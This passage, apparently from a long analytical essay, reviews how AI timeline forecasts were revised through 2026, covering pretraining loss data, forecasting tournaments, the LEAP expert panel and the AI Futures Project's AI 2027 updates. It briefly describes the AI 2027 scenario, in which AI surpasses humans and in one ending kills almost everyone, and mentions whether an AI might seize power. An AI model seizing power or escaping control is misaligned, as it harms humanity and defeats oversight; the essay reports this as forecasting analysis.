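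Anthropic's evidence about its own research was stronger but selective. The company reported that Claude now wrote 80% of its merged code and succeeded at about 75% of hard, open-ended programming tasks, up from 10% nine months earlier. It also reported that when its staff thought they had chosen the wrong research direction, Mythos suggested a better one 64% of the time. When the staff thought they had chosen well, AI did better only 20% of the time. AI models judged the comparisons. METR warns that reports of AI's contributions to AI research are biased toward successes. It also notes that faster progress in capabilities can be seen only after a finished model has those capabilities, so measurements of it always lag.

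Revenue is hard evidence because customers have to pay. Anthropic's annualized revenue reached $47 billion in May, and the price of renting an Nvidia H100, a chip from 2022, had risen 50% since December, although chip prices usually fall. Wiblin thinks the argument that AI is useless is dead, and these figures justify that view. They are much weaker evidence about AGI, since a very good coding tool could also sell this well. The growth rate also can't be extrapolated far, because if it continued, Anthropic's revenue would match the world economy's current output in early 2028.

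The main evidence against acceleration came from AI running small businesses. Andon Labs put an AI in charge of a café in Stockholm. The AI hired two baristas and the café served customers, but its bank balance fell from $18,000 to $2,000 in two months. The AI also ordered 120 eggs, though the café had no way to cook them. Wiblin points out that most new cafés run by people fail too, so the losses alone are weak evidence. A simulated vending-machine business gives a clearer comparison. The best models finished with around $10,000, up from $1,000 a year earlier, but its designers think a good human player could make over $60,000. Wiblin could not tell whether AI was improving faster or slower at such messy work than at tasks with clear answers, and he considers this one of the most important open questions in forecasting AGI.

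Wiblin also took back part of his January argument. An analysis by Redwood Research, an AI safety organization, found that as models took on longer tasks, each success still cost about 3% of what it would cost to have a person do the task. Models were reasoning for longer mostly because people were giving them bigger jobs. Since this was one analysis of one set of tasks, Wiblin did not treat it as final, but he no longer expected cost to hold AI back much over the next few years.

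Overall, he shortened his timelines by about a year. In January, he would have been shocked to see fully automated AI research in 2027 and found it plausible only from 2029 or 2030. By July, he found it imaginable in 2027 and plausible in 2028, though he still thought it might take until the mid-2030s. He had good reason to move only a year after five surprises in favor of shorter timelines, because useful agents, rapidly growing revenue and faster work at Anthropic are largely effects of better coding models and should not count as three independent pieces of evidence.

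Wiblin was too cautious about mathematics. He called the unit distance result ambiguous, partly because OpenAI had not said how much computing it had used to get one success, and he noted that the boom he once expected in AI mathematics had not come. OpenAI's October release of mathematical manuscripts settled both points. Broader measures have also risen since July. Globaia reports that Claude Fable 5.2 scored 174 on Epoch's index in November, a rise of about 1.9 points a month since March, compared with 1.2 a month in the seven months after GPT-5. Epoch recalculates old scores as it adds models, which can shift them by a few points, so the true difference may be smaller. Globaia also leaves open whether the November jump is a one-off.

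### The record of pretraining loss

The strongest evidence that something changed in 2026 comes from the same record of OpenAI's pretraining loss that supports the pessimists of 2025. The loss stayed almost flat from GPT-4 to GPT-5.2, then fell from around 0.9 to below 0.8 in less than a year. METR's *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (2026) calculates that it has fallen about seven times as fast since early 2026 as from 2022 through 2025, but standard scaling laws, the formulas that relate a model's loss to its size, data and computing power, suggest a slowdown.

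This is a strong signal because such a fall would be very unlikely if OpenAI's pretraining had continued as before. The Mythos jump depended on one release, but this fall covers a series of models from GPT-5.3 to GPT-6.2, with a further drop for the next internal model. Unlike test scores, the measure is far from any known maximum and doesn't depend on anyone's choice of tasks.

The record still has weaknesses. It covers one company, and according to The Vanguard USA's *OpenAI's Pachocki Proposes Perplexity as AI Safety Metric* (2026), the text the models had to predict came from OpenAI's own code. The philosopher Toby Ord worries that the shape of the curve is an artifact of measurement. Zvi doubts this but notes that there is little test data. OpenAI also may not have corrected for a post-GPT-4 change in how its models divide text into pieces. That could make the flat period look flatter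 than it was and exaggerate the factor of seven, but it would not explain the later fall.

A sevenfold faster fall in loss also does not mean that AI is improving seven times as fast. Loss does not translate directly into success at tasks, and the reasoning methods that drove progress until late 2025 do not lower loss. The baseline was also a period when pretraining had nearly stalled, so even a return to healthy progress would look dramatic. The record is strong evidence that pretraining at OpenAI sped up, moderate evidence that AI progress in general did, and weak evidence that AI is now driving its own improvement. Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Calls For Common AI Safety Limits* reports that OpenAI attributes the change mainly to long-term investment in research and computing, and partly to automation.

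Later models will help distinguish these explanations. If the loss fell mostly because of a few large investments, it should level off until the next ones produce results, much as Anthropic's progress did after Mythos. If automated research is becoming the main cause, the loss should keep falling quickly even when computing power grows no faster than before. OpenAI expects new abilities to appear when the loss reaches about 0.68 to 0.70, but says it does not know what they will be. Anyone who wants to learn from the next release can write down now when she expects a model to reach that range and which abilities would surprise her.

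## Expert and forecaster panels that repeated their forecasts

A person can check her judgment by writing down a forecast before the result is known. Forecasting panels do this with hundreds of people, and some ask them the same questions again later. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* scores a tournament the institute held in 2022. Since June 2025, the institute has also run a panel that answers questions about AI nearly every month. In both the tournament and the panel, most forecasters expected AI to improve more slowly than it did. It is harder to tell whether they have also underestimated its effects on society.

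### The 2022 tournament

The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament ran from June to October 2022, ending shortly before ChatGPT came out. Its 169 participants were superforecasters and experts on subjects such as AI, climate change and nuclear war. They had incentives to forecast accurately and to argue persuasively. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*, released in September 2025, covers the 38 of the tournament's 172 questions that had known answers by then.

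Four of the outcomes concerned AI. Three were scores on tests of competition mathematics (MATH), broad knowledge (MMLU) and understanding long texts (QuALITY). The fourth was a gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad, which AI systems achieved in July 2025. Both groups had thought most of these outcomes unlikely:

| What happened | Probability from superforecasters | Probability from domain experts |
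|---|---|---|
| MATH score | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| MMLU score | 7.2% | 25% |
| QuALITY score | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Olympiad gold by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

The experts gave each outcome two to four times as much probability as the superforecasters did, so someone who had trusted both groups equally on AI should now trust the experts more. The olympiad ratio alone, a little under 4 to 1 in the experts' favor, is a safer guide than the product of all four ratios, 65 to 1. The four results were not independent, since they all depended on how fast language models improved between 2022 and 2025.

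The experts' advantage on AI may also come partly from optimism about their own fields. Experts expected more progress than superforecasters in both AI and climate technology, which made them more accurate about AI and less accurate about climate technology. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram in 2024, while the median forecast was $4.50 among superforecasters and $3.50 among experts. Machines that capture carbon dioxide from the air removed 10,000 tonnes that year, while superforecasters had expected 320,000 and experts 600,000. Across all 38 questions, the two groups were about equally accurate.

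### Why a trend line was hard to beat

Both groups did much better than a sample of educated members of the public, whose typical score would have ranked at about the 3rd percentile of participants. But individual participants failed to beat two simple rules: predicting no change and extending the current trend. The Forecasting Research Institute explains that many questions were about unlikely events, which did not happen, or about quantities that change slowly.

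Taking the median of everyone's forecasts raised accuracy by about one standard deviation, roughly the distance from the middle of the field to the top sixth. There was weak evidence that the median beat the no-change rule, but none that it beat the trend. A median cancels out errors when some forecasters guess too high and others too low, but not errors that most of them share, and most participants guessed too low on AI.

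A trend line is therefore a useful check on any forecast about AI. Someone making a forecast can work out what the past few years' rate of progress would imply and ask what reason she has to expect something different. She still has to choose which kind of trend to project. Lennart Heim, a researcher on computing power with a strong forecasting record, says in RAND's *Forecasting Like a Pro* that he asks whether a trend is linear or exponential. A quantity that grew from 1 to 2 in a year will reach 5 after three more years if it keeps adding one a year, and 16 if it keeps doubling.

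The institute had also hoped to use short-run accuracy to judge whose views on long-run risks deserve more trust, but in this tournament the correlations between participants' accuracy and their estimates of various risks by 2100 were all close to zero. Neither the olympiad result nor a superforecaster's good record on other questions could therefore settle whether experts were right to worry about extinction. The institute later tried another approach, having skeptics and worried experts argue for eight weeks.

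More of the tournament's questions will resolve in 2030. One is whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will have affirmed by then that AGI exists. Superforecasters gave this a 1% chance and experts 9%.

### Whether forecasters learn from a miss

A single underestimate of AI could be bad luck, so a better test of how people update is whether their forecasts improve after they see their mistake. Sarma and colleagues describe a contest, run by the machine-learning researcher Jacob Steinhardt from 2021 to 2023, in which forecasters predicted scores on AI tests. The actual scores were far above what most forecasters had thought likely. By the second year, machine-learning researchers had become better calibrated, meaning that their probabilities more closely matched how often the predicted outcomes occurred. The superforecasters kept underestimating progress, even though they had seen results that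 should have changed their approach.

AI researchers have also changed their forecasts, mostly in one large step. Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026) covers four rounds of a survey in which the research group AI Impacts asked researchers when there would be a 50% chance that machines could do every task better and more cheaply than people. The median answer was 2061 in 2016 and 2059 in 2022. It then fell to 2047 in 2023, the year after ChatGPT's release, and to 2042 in December 2024. The December 2024 results were not published until September 2026.

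Each round surveys people who have recently published at leading AI conferences and journals, so a change between rounds does not necessarily mean that the same researchers changed their minds. The latest round had 1,580 usable responses from almost 20,000 invitations. Its median date for the automation of all occupations was 2098, 56 years later than its date for all tasks, although the two questions sound similar. A shift of a few years in either date therefore means less than it seems to. To track properly how people revise their beliefs, a survey has to ask the same people the same question twice.

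### LEAP and its impact scale

The institute's current panel, known as LEAP, does this. It recruited 339 experts, including computer scientists, economists, AI company employees and policy researchers (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025, *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*). The panel also has 60 superforecasters and about 1,400 members of the public. Experts earn $2,000 for a full year of surveys, and the median expert spent 44 minutes on each of the first three.

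Of the people who accepted, 8% worked at a top AI lab, compared with 18% of those invited. Another difference was that 28% of those who accepted had ties to effective altruism, a movement in which concern about AI is common, compared with 14% of those invited. Weighting the answers to correct for these differences changed the results little.

In summer 2025, the panel forecast how much AI will have affected society by 2040, using a scale from Nate Silver's book *On the Edge*. Silver modeled it on the Richter scale and, as Zvi notes in *AI and the Technological Richter Scale*, made it logarithmic, so each level represents a multiple of the impact of the level below. Level 7 is a technology of the decade, such as credit cards, level 8 a technology of the century, such as electricity, level 9 a technology of the millennium, such as agriculture, and level 10 is comparable to the rise of humans.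 Each panelist divided 100% probability among the levels, which gives an expected level for each panelist.

The institute repeated the question in April and May 2026. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, it compares the answers of the 264 experts and superforecasters who took part both times:

| Group | Summer 2025 | Spring 2026 | Change |
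|---|---|---|---|
| Experts | 7.86 | 8.06 | +0.20 |
| Superforecasters | 7.50 | 7.89 | +0.39 |

The public moved from 7.18 to 7.25. If each level means ten times the impact of the one below, a rise of 0.20 corresponds to about 1.6 times the impact and a rise of 0.39 to about 2.5 times. In summer 2025, superforecasters most often chose "technology of the decade" as the most likely level. By spring 2026, they most often chose "technology of the century", as the experts had from the start.

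In 2025, experts gave an average chance of 32% that AI would reach at least level 9. In 2026, they gave 35%. Evidence with a likelihood ratio of about 1.14 would produce that change, and would move someone from 50% to only 53%. The ratio is rough because the averages come from slightly different sets of experts, but it shows that nine months of AI news changed the forecasts of the panel as a whole very little.

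Individuals often moved much more. From their first answer, 15% of participants rose by more than one level and 11% fell by more than one, while 74% stayed within one level. Some of those who moved presumably drew opposite conclusions from the same news. Others may have forgotten their first answer and interpreted a vague scale differently the second time. Asking some panelists again after two weeks would show how much of the movement is noise.

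The wording of a question can also mislead readers. According to comments on the Forecasting Research Institute's *Introducing LEAP*, the institute revised its first report after readers noticed a problem with a question about the speed of AI progress. The question asked panelists to predict what the panel would say in 2030, rather than how likely rapid progress is.

### Forecasts that events soon overtook

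Some of LEAP's forecasts about AI capabilities were out of date within months. In late 2025, the panel forecast the top AI score on the hard problems in LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test. The median expert expected 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*. Soon after the survey closed, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 33%.

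That miss was less bad than it looks. One reader pointed out that the test had only 15 problems. The four best earlier models had each solved one, and together they had solved three different problems. GPT-5.2 solved five, which raised that total by only two. Luck alone is still unlikely to explain the score, because a model with a true success rate of 14% on such problems would solve five or more out of 15 only about 5% of the time. But the question counted the best score by any model, so several models had a chance to get lucky.

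The spring 2026 survey asked how long METR's 80% time horizon would be by the end of the year. The horizon was 1.5 hours when the survey opened on April 20, and the median expert predicted 3.4 hours. That forecast implies a doubling about every seven months, which was METR's older trend. The faster trend, a doubling every four months, would have given 6.4 hours. On May 8, while the survey was still open, METR published a result of 3 hours and 6 minutes for a preview of Claude Mythos.

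For a longer horizon, the experts were more cautious than either trend. They gave a 50% chance that a model would reach an eight-hour horizon at 80% success by 2030, but even with a doubling every seven months, a model would reach it around September 2027. The superforecasters' median was 2028. They also expected AGI slightly earlier than the experts did, with a median date of 2047 compared with 2050, assuming it arrives this century. The 2022 gap between the two groups had therefore closed, and on some questions reversed.

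Mythos may have been ahead of the trend because it was unusually large, but its size alone is not a good enough reason to expect progress to slow down.

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Wave 2* (2025) summarizes an August and September 2025 survey of 277 experts. One question was how likely AI was to solve, or substantially help to solve, a Millennium Prize Problem. These are seven famous mathematics problems named in 2000, and only one had been solved by the time of the survey. The median expert gave a 20% chance by 2030 and 60% by 2040. Fourteen months after the survey, Alpöge and Claude proved the Riemann hypothesis, another of the seven. Alpöge chose the line of attack, but the question required only substantial help from AI.

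To see how surprising the proof was, suppose each expert thought it had the same chance of arriving each month until the end of 2030. The median expert's 20% then implies about a 5% chance of a solution in the first 14 months. Murphy and colleagues report that a quarter of experts gave 50% or more by 2030 and another quarter gave 10% or less. The same calculation gives 14% for a forecast of 50% and about 2% for a forecast of 10%, so the proof was around six times as likely under the first forecast as under the second. It is good evidence for the experts who expected rapid progress in mathematics, but it is one event, and it is much weaker evidence about who is right on other subjects.

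Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* found that median forecasts for the end of 2025 were close to the results on most tests. For FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, the median forecast was 40% and the best score was 40.7%. The main exception was Cybench, a cybersecurity test, where forecasts were 20 percentage points too low. The forecasters were predicting only about a year ahead, and many had just seen a surprising result on FrontierMath. Forecasts that events quickly overtake also attract more attention than roughly accurate ones, so a list of LEAP's misses exaggerates how often the panel is wrong.

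### Underreaction or reasonable caution

LEAP's experts have raised their estimates of AI's social impact only slightly, while AI capabilities have repeatedly exceeded their forecasts. Whether this is underreaction depends on how closely impact follows capability.

Several panelists argued that societal change follows AI progress slowly. One wrote that radical change in major systems takes longer than four or five years. Another compared the economy to world shipping, where a narrow canal becomes a bigger obstacle as ships multiply. Similarly, when AI speeds up some jobs, the slow ones around them matter more. Firms may also take years to reorganize. Whether AI reaches a given ability in 2027 or 2030 could therefore make little difference to how its impact compares with electricity's in 2040. Also, someone who already expected fast progress in 2025 had no reason to raise her estimate when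 it came.

The last argument does not fit this panel well, because many of its experts did not expect such fast progress. The panel also forecast larger effects from more capable AI. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts Forecast Rapid AI Progress Could Bring Health and Wealth Without Happiness*, from June and July 2026, panelists forecast the effects of slow and rapid AI progress by 2030. With slow progress, the median expert expected tuberculosis, HIV/AIDS and malaria to cause 1.65 million deaths in 2050, compared with 500,000 with rapid progress. The forecasts for US life expectancy in 2100 were 85 years with slow progress and 95 with rapid progress. With rapid progress, rich countries' economies were expected to grow by 5% a year in 2050, up from about 2% recently. But forecasters expected life satisfaction to stay almost flat however fast AI improved.

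Risk estimates also depended on the speed of AI progress. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* covers the risk of an AI-related catastrophe in which more than a tenth of humanity dies within a five-year period. The median expert put the chance of this happening by 2100 at 2% if progress is slow and 10% if it is rapid.

An expert who holds these views and then learns that AI is improving faster than she thought should raise her estimates of its impact, though perhaps not by much. Suppose she considers only those two scenarios and doubles her probability of rapid progress from 20% to 40%. Her overall estimate of catastrophe should rise from 3.6% to 5.2%. It rises by less than her probability of rapid progress because catastrophe is possible even if progress is slow and isn't certain if progress is rapid.

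The case that forecasters underreact is therefore strong for capabilities, where they have missed in the same direction since 2021, but only moderate for social impact. A rise of 0.20 levels is in the right direction, but few impact forecasts have resolved, so nobody can yet say that it should have been 0.5. The panel predicts, for example, that AI will assist 18% of American working hours in 2030, up from about 4% in late 2024. If AI use at work passes 18% well before then, slow adoption will no longer justify the panel's caution.

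An event can be relevant to a forecast without resolving the question. In the June 2026 survey, the median expert gave a 50% chance that the United States, Britain or the European Union would restrict the initial release of an AI system on safety grounds by 2030. Two days after the survey closed, the US government ordered the suspension of foreign nationals' access to Anthropic's Mythos 5 and Fable 5. The order did not count because both models had already been released, but it was still evidence that governments were willing to restrict AI. A panelist who ignored it for that reason would have been underreacting.

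### Frequent, small updates

Several of these forecasts were out of date soon after panelists made them. Forecasters who can revise have to decide how often to do so and by how much. Atanasov, Witkowski and colleagues (2020) studied these choices in *Small Steps to Accuracy*, using data from the four-year tournament, funded by US intelligence, that produced the first superforecasters. Participants made over 400,000 predictions on almost 500 geopolitical questions and could change their answers until a question closed. The researchers measured how often each person revised a forecast, how large the revisions were, and how often the person confirmed the old number.

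The most accurate forecasters made frequent, small updates. The least skilled forecasters tended to confirm their first answer or to make rare, large changes. Forecasters who updated often also looked at more information, scored higher on open-mindedness and improved over time.

People who made small updates owed much of their advantage to better first forecasts, which needed less correction, so making smaller revisions won't necessarily make someone more accurate. Someone whose first forecast is badly wrong should make a large change as soon as she finds out. Updating often is easier advice to follow, since it mainly requires checking for news. Heim, for example, reads the daily news with open forecasting questions in mind. Sometimes he changes his forecast at once, but other times he only notes a sign to watch for.

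### When change is abrupt

Most geopolitical situations change gradually, so a large revision to a forecast is often a mistake. If someone thinks there is a 20% chance of a coup by the end of the year, she should lower her estimate a little after every quiet week. AI progress sometimes comes suddenly, and forecasters then need to make large revisions.

The Millennium question shows both kinds of change. With no relevant news, a forecaster who began at 20% in September 2025 should have drifted down to about 16% by November 2026 because less time remained. But the unit distance result in May and OpenAI's release of mathematical manuscripts in October should have pushed her well above 20%, and the Riemann proof, once mathematicians had confirmed it, should have taken her to nearly 100%. If she checked often, she would have made several moderate increases and a smaller final jump, instead of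 the single large jump that someone who checked only once a year would have made.

AI progress sometimes jumps without warning. According to *How 2025 AI Forecasts Fared So Far*, one group of forecasters predicted end-of-2025 FrontierMath scores when the record was about 2%. In December 2024, OpenAI's o3 scored 24%, passing their median forecast a year early. People who answered after o3's result gave much higher numbers, and anyone who revised only slightly would have stayed too low.

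Checking often is therefore still good advice when change is abrupt, but keeping every revision small is not. The faster the subject is changing, the more out of date a forecaster who checks rarely will be. A nine-month-old figure for METR's time horizon is too low by a factor of 2.4 when the horizon doubles every seven months, and by a factor of almost 5 when it doubles every four months. LEAP's panelists answer questions nearly every month, but nine months passed before they saw the impact question again, so nobody can tell which events changed their minds.

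AI models could make frequent forecasts much cheaper. The forecaster Robert de Neufville wrote in 2025 that the best models could not compete with the best human forecasters. In *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026), he now thinks they are close. He cites a July finding by the institute that AI agents have probably reached parity with skilled human forecasters on its ForecastBench test. De Neufville works with an AI forecasting company, so he has a stake in the matter. Good Judgment, which manages the superforecaster pool, also has a stake. It argues in *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* that superforecasters working with AI are better than either alone.

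In September 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute began publishing catastrophe forecasts from a group of AI models that can update them in close to real time. The institute's *Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts* (2026) justifies using the models partly by their accuracy, which now approaches that of superforecasters. But that accuracy was measured on questions that resolve soon. In the 2022 tournament, accuracy on such questions was almost no help in deciding whose estimates of long-run risk to believe, and there is no evidence yet that it helps more when the forecaster is an AI.

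## A published timeline forecast revised in both directions

LEAP's surveys show how much its panelists changed their forecasts, but not which events changed their minds. The AI Futures Project, a small research group, publishes its reasons along with its AGI forecasts, which it has revised several times since April 2025. Its two main forecasters first moved their dates later by two to four years, but by November 2026 they expected AI to take over AI research during 2027.

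### A scenario set in 2027

Daniel Kokotajlo founded the group after leaving OpenAI in 2024. In 2021 he had written a detailed prediction of the next five years in AI, which Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027* describes as mostly right so far. Scott Alexander, who writes the blog, helped write the sequel, so he is not a neutral judge.

That sequel, *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025), is a scenario in which AI agents improve until a leading company automates coding in early 2027. AI then takes over AI research and becomes far more capable than any human within about a year. In one ending AI kills almost everyone in 2030, and in the other the company slows down and keeps control.

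The title made the forecast look more definite than it was. The authors thought 2027 was the single most likely year (the mode), but their medians were later. Suppose someone gives AGI a 5% chance of arriving before 2027, 20% in 2027, 15% in 2028, 10% in 2029 and 50% later or never. Her mode is 2027, but her median is the end of 2029. In AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027*, Lifland, a coauthor with a strong forecasting record, explains that the dates roughly matched Kokotajlo's median when the team began writing. Before publication, that median moved later, but changing the story to 2028 or 2029 would have taken a lot of work.

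### Later dates in 2025, earlier ones in spring 2026

The group forecasts several milestones. An Automated Coder exists when a leading AI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for software engineering. By AGI, the group means an AI at least as good as top human experts at virtually all mental tasks. The table combines AGI medians from the AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* with the shift of about a year and a half in the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026):

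| Date of forecast | Kokotajlo's median | Lifland's median |
|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | 2028 | 2031 |
| July–August 2025 | End of 2029 | 2033 |
| November 2025 | 2030 | 2035 |
| January 2026 | December 2030 | January 2035 |
| April 2026 | About mid-2029 | About mid-2033 |

In the three months to April 2026, Kokotajlo moved his forecast for the arrival of an Automated Coder from late 2029 to mid-2028, and Lifland moved his from early 2032 to mid-2030.

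Lifland's 2025 revisions came largely from changes to the forecasting model. In July he corrected errors in it and accounted for METR's finding that AI had slowed developers down. In November he revised his forecast again after seeing early results from a new forecasting model, which the group released in December. Kokotajlo gave more weight to events, saying that progress was somewhat slower than in the scenario. He had already moved his forecast from 2027 to 2028 in February 2025 because of an argument by Lifland and a colleague, and he suspected that the slowdown in pretraining had made him more receptive to it.

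The forecasters revised their timeline in April 2026, after METR had released an improved version of its time-horizon measure and results for Gemini 3, GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.6 had continued the fast trend. They changed two parameters. Kokotajlo cut the assumed doubling time for time horizons from 5.5 months to 4, and Lifland cut it to 4.5. Kokotajlo also lowered his estimate of the 80% time horizon an Automated Coder would need, from three years to one.

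METR's 80% horizon was about 1.5 hours in April. By simple extrapolation, reaching three working years of 2,000 hours each would take about 12 doublings, or 66 months at the old rate and 48 at Kokotajlo's new one. If one working year is enough, it would take about 42 months at the new rate. The faster doubling time shortens the estimate by 18 months, and the lower requirement shortens it by another 6. The group's model gives earlier dates because it allows the doublings to speed up.

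METR's data can support a faster doubling time, but nobody has measured what time horizon would let a company do without its engineers. Kokotajlo lowered the required horizon because Opus 4.6 impressed him. He may be right, but someone less impressed could look at the same data and leave it at three years.

### The uplift model

In August 2026, the AI Futures Project added two methods that avoid this problem. One extrapolates the leading AI company's revenue. The other, which the group prefers, extrapolates coding uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up software engineers at the leading companies.

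The simple version of the uplift method has three parameters. Kokotajlo's medians were a present uplift of 2x, a doubling time of 5 months and an uplift of 20x for an Automated Coder. The quantity that doubles is uplift minus one, because an AI that gives no help has an uplift of 1x:

months to go = doubling time × log₂[(final uplift − 1) ÷ (present uplift − 1)]

As uplift rises from 2x to 20x, uplift minus one rises from 1 to 19, which is about 4.25 doublings. At 5 months per doubling, this takes 21 months and puts the Automated Coder in May 2028. At 3.6 months per doubling, it takes 15 months, and the date moves to November 2027. The final uplift matters less than the doubling time, since requiring 32x instead of 20x adds only three and a half months at the slower rate.

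The present uplift matters much more, and nobody knows it well. Kokotajlo treated 1.04x, from METR's second trial, as roughly the lowest plausible value. At the other end, an Anthropic staff survey in April gave an average of 4x. He also considered a private estimate of 1.7x for AI research labor as a whole by Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher he respects. These starting points give very different waits:

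| Present uplift | Months to 20x, doubling every 5 months | Months to 20x, doubling every 3.6 months |
|---|---|---|
| 1.04x | 44 | 32 |
| 1.2x | 33 | 24 |
| 2x | 21 | 15 |
| 4x | 13 | 10 |

With a five-month doubling time, the highest starting point puts the Automated Coder in autumn 2027 and the lowest in spring 2030. Outside data have not settled which starting point is right. Epoch AI looked for uplift in the public code of OpenAI's Codex, but it had to rely on language models to estimate how long the work would have taken without AI.

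The doubling time also depends on employees' reports. The figure in Anthropic's surveys rose from 1.25x to 4x in seven months, which implies a doubling about every two months. The group lengthened this to three and a half months because the model in the later survey was ahead of the long-term trend. Kokotajlo settled on five months, partly out of respect for colleagues who thought growth was slower. The two survey figures are hard to compare, since the earlier one is a median for 30 of the heaviest users of Claude Code and the later one is a different kind of average.

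The group argues that employees overstating their uplift distorts the doubling time only if the bias is growing. That is true if they exaggerate the gain (uplift minus one) by a constant factor, but not if they exaggerate their total speed by a constant factor, as METR's first trial might suggest. If both survey answers were 1.2 times too high, the true values would be about 1.04x and 3.3x, and uplift minus one would have doubled almost six times instead of three and a half. The starting point would be lower, but growth would be faster. Small errors in an uplift close to 1x can therefore change the forecast a great deal.

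A reader objected on the AI Futures Project's blog that even a very large uplift doesn't show that AI can work without human coders. The reply was that AI will take over coding gradually, so uplift is a fair proxy for how close it is to doing all the work. But the reader has a point. If AI did 95% of the work instantly and people had to do the other 5%, uplift would be 20x, but a company that fired its engineers could finish nothing. A 20x uplift would indicate an Automated Coder only if AI could also do the last few percent, even if badly.

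All three methods gave similar dates for an Automated Coder. Kokotajlo found this striking because he had guessed the parameters without working out the results, and it made him slightly more confident. But the same few people chose the parameters for every method, and a better coding model raises time horizons, uplift and revenue together. The group also acknowledges it may have been subconsciously biased toward confirming its existing views. Lifland had seen results from the simple uplift model before he set his own uplift parameters. Having someone else choose the parameters, or fixing them before running the model, would make the agreement more convincing.

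### Grading the scenario

Kokotajlo also uses *AI 2027* as a forecasting tool. He writes a detailed trajectory, waits, checks whether events are following it, estimates how fast they are moving compared with the scenario, and adjusts the rest of the forecast to match. For example, *AI 2027* had the leading company reaching a $500 billion valuation in June 2025, two months after publication. OpenAI reached it in October, after six months, so events moved at about a third of the scenario's pace on that measure.

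In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) estimated in February that overall progress was at about 65% of the scenario's pace. The scenario had placed coding automation at the start of 2027, 21 months after publication. At 65% of the pace, those 21 months become 32, which moves coding automation to late 2027. Lifland and Kokotajlo then allowed for slower growth in computing power and staff, which moved it to mid-2028. By August, with more data, the group put the pace at 70–90%. At 75%, the 21 months become 28, and coding automation arrives in mid-2027.

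The grade depends heavily on the averaging method. In February, averaging over categories of prediction gave 58–66%, while averaging over individual predictions gave 75%, and the median for individual predictions was 84%. For the August grade, the group also dropped older predictions, including test scores for mid-2025. One of the scenario's clearest misses was its prediction of an 85% score on a coding test by mid-2025, when the best model reached only 74.5%. Some of the apparent speedup could therefore come from the change in method.

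The scenario was most accurate on business and coding. OpenAI's annualized revenue reached about $20 billion by the end of 2025, compared with a predicted $18 billion, and coding agents became widely used when the scenario predicted. It was less accurate on politics. It predicted that by mid-2026 China would have merged its AI projects and made computing power a national priority. The group hasn't heard of this happening and thinks it would have. However, the gap between Chinese and American models was about seven months, close to the six in the scenario.

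The group's biggest numerical error was predicting that AI would become much more prominent in the public's concerns. The survey it had chosen to measure this showed no change. The group now wonders whether it chose the wrong survey, because AI does seem more prominent than a year ago. That may well be true, but forecasters who replace a measure only after it goes against them will overestimate their accuracy.

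Even a pace of 70% compares well with other forecasts from the period. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, finds that superforecasters, AI experts and the public expected slower progress than occurred over the previous 18 months. Those who expected faster progress were mainly AI company leaders, and they were only slightly too optimistic. *AI 2027* also predicted somewhat faster progress than occurred, but anyone who relied on its coding forecasts would have been less surprised by 2026 than most people were.

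Scenario tracking works only while events follow roughly the same path as the story. A single multiplier can't correct a story whose events happen in the wrong order, and a good record on coding is little evidence of whether an AI would later seize power. The February grade covered nine months in which the scenario predicted fairly ordinary progress, but the scenario's strangest claims concern 2027 and later.

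### The November revision

Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) moved their dates sharply earlier in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* on November 10, five days after METR published its study of Anthropic. Their main milestone was now a Superhuman AI Researcher, which is reached when a company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on the world's best human researchers without AI. In August, Kokotajlo had given a 50% chance of this before 2029, and Lifland's median had been about 2030. Now every author thought it would probably arrive in 2027. They also gave a 35–65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work would arrive before 2028.

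Most of the change came from METR's estimate that Anthropic's progress was about 1.9 times as fast as before, and that AI caused about 80% of the speedup. Since 80% of the extra 0.9 is about 0.7, AI alone would make progress about 1.7 times as fast. Lifland and colleagues calculate that this is five months ahead of *AI 2027*. In August, even Kokotajlo's version of their model had given less than a 4% chance of such a large effect by November.

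Bayes' rule shows why this was a problem for the model as well as for the dates. According to a reader's comment on the AI Futures Project's blog, Kokotajlo's August probability of AGI by the end of 2027 was 23%. Suppose METR's result alone raised it to 65%, the top of the November range, which implies a likelihood ratio of about 6. If the model gave the result at most a 4% chance overall, then the chance was at most about 11% assuming AGI arrives by the end of 2027, and about 2% assuming it doesn't. A result that is unlikely in both cases suggests that the model was missing something.

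Lifland and colleagues made a new forecast by keeping only the simulated futures in which AI was speeding up progress by 1.7 times in November. In half of those, a Superhuman AI Researcher arrived by February 2027. This is the right procedure if the model is sound and the world followed one of its less likely paths, but if the model is wrong, the remaining simulations share its errors. They looked for the cause but reached no firm conclusion. They also tried simpler extrapolations, which gave dates from mid-2027 to mid-2028.

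The new dates also depend on an uncertain measurement. The low end of METR's range is a pace 1.3 times the old one. At that pace, AI's effect would be about 1.24x instead of 1.7x, and the forecasters would have had much less reason to change their dates. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) quotes a skeptic of intelligence-explosion scenarios who said the redacted report "is missing too much". In *Quickly, There’s No Time*, Zvi agrees with the direction of the update but worries that some people are taking it too far. He puts the chance of a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027 somewhat below 50%.

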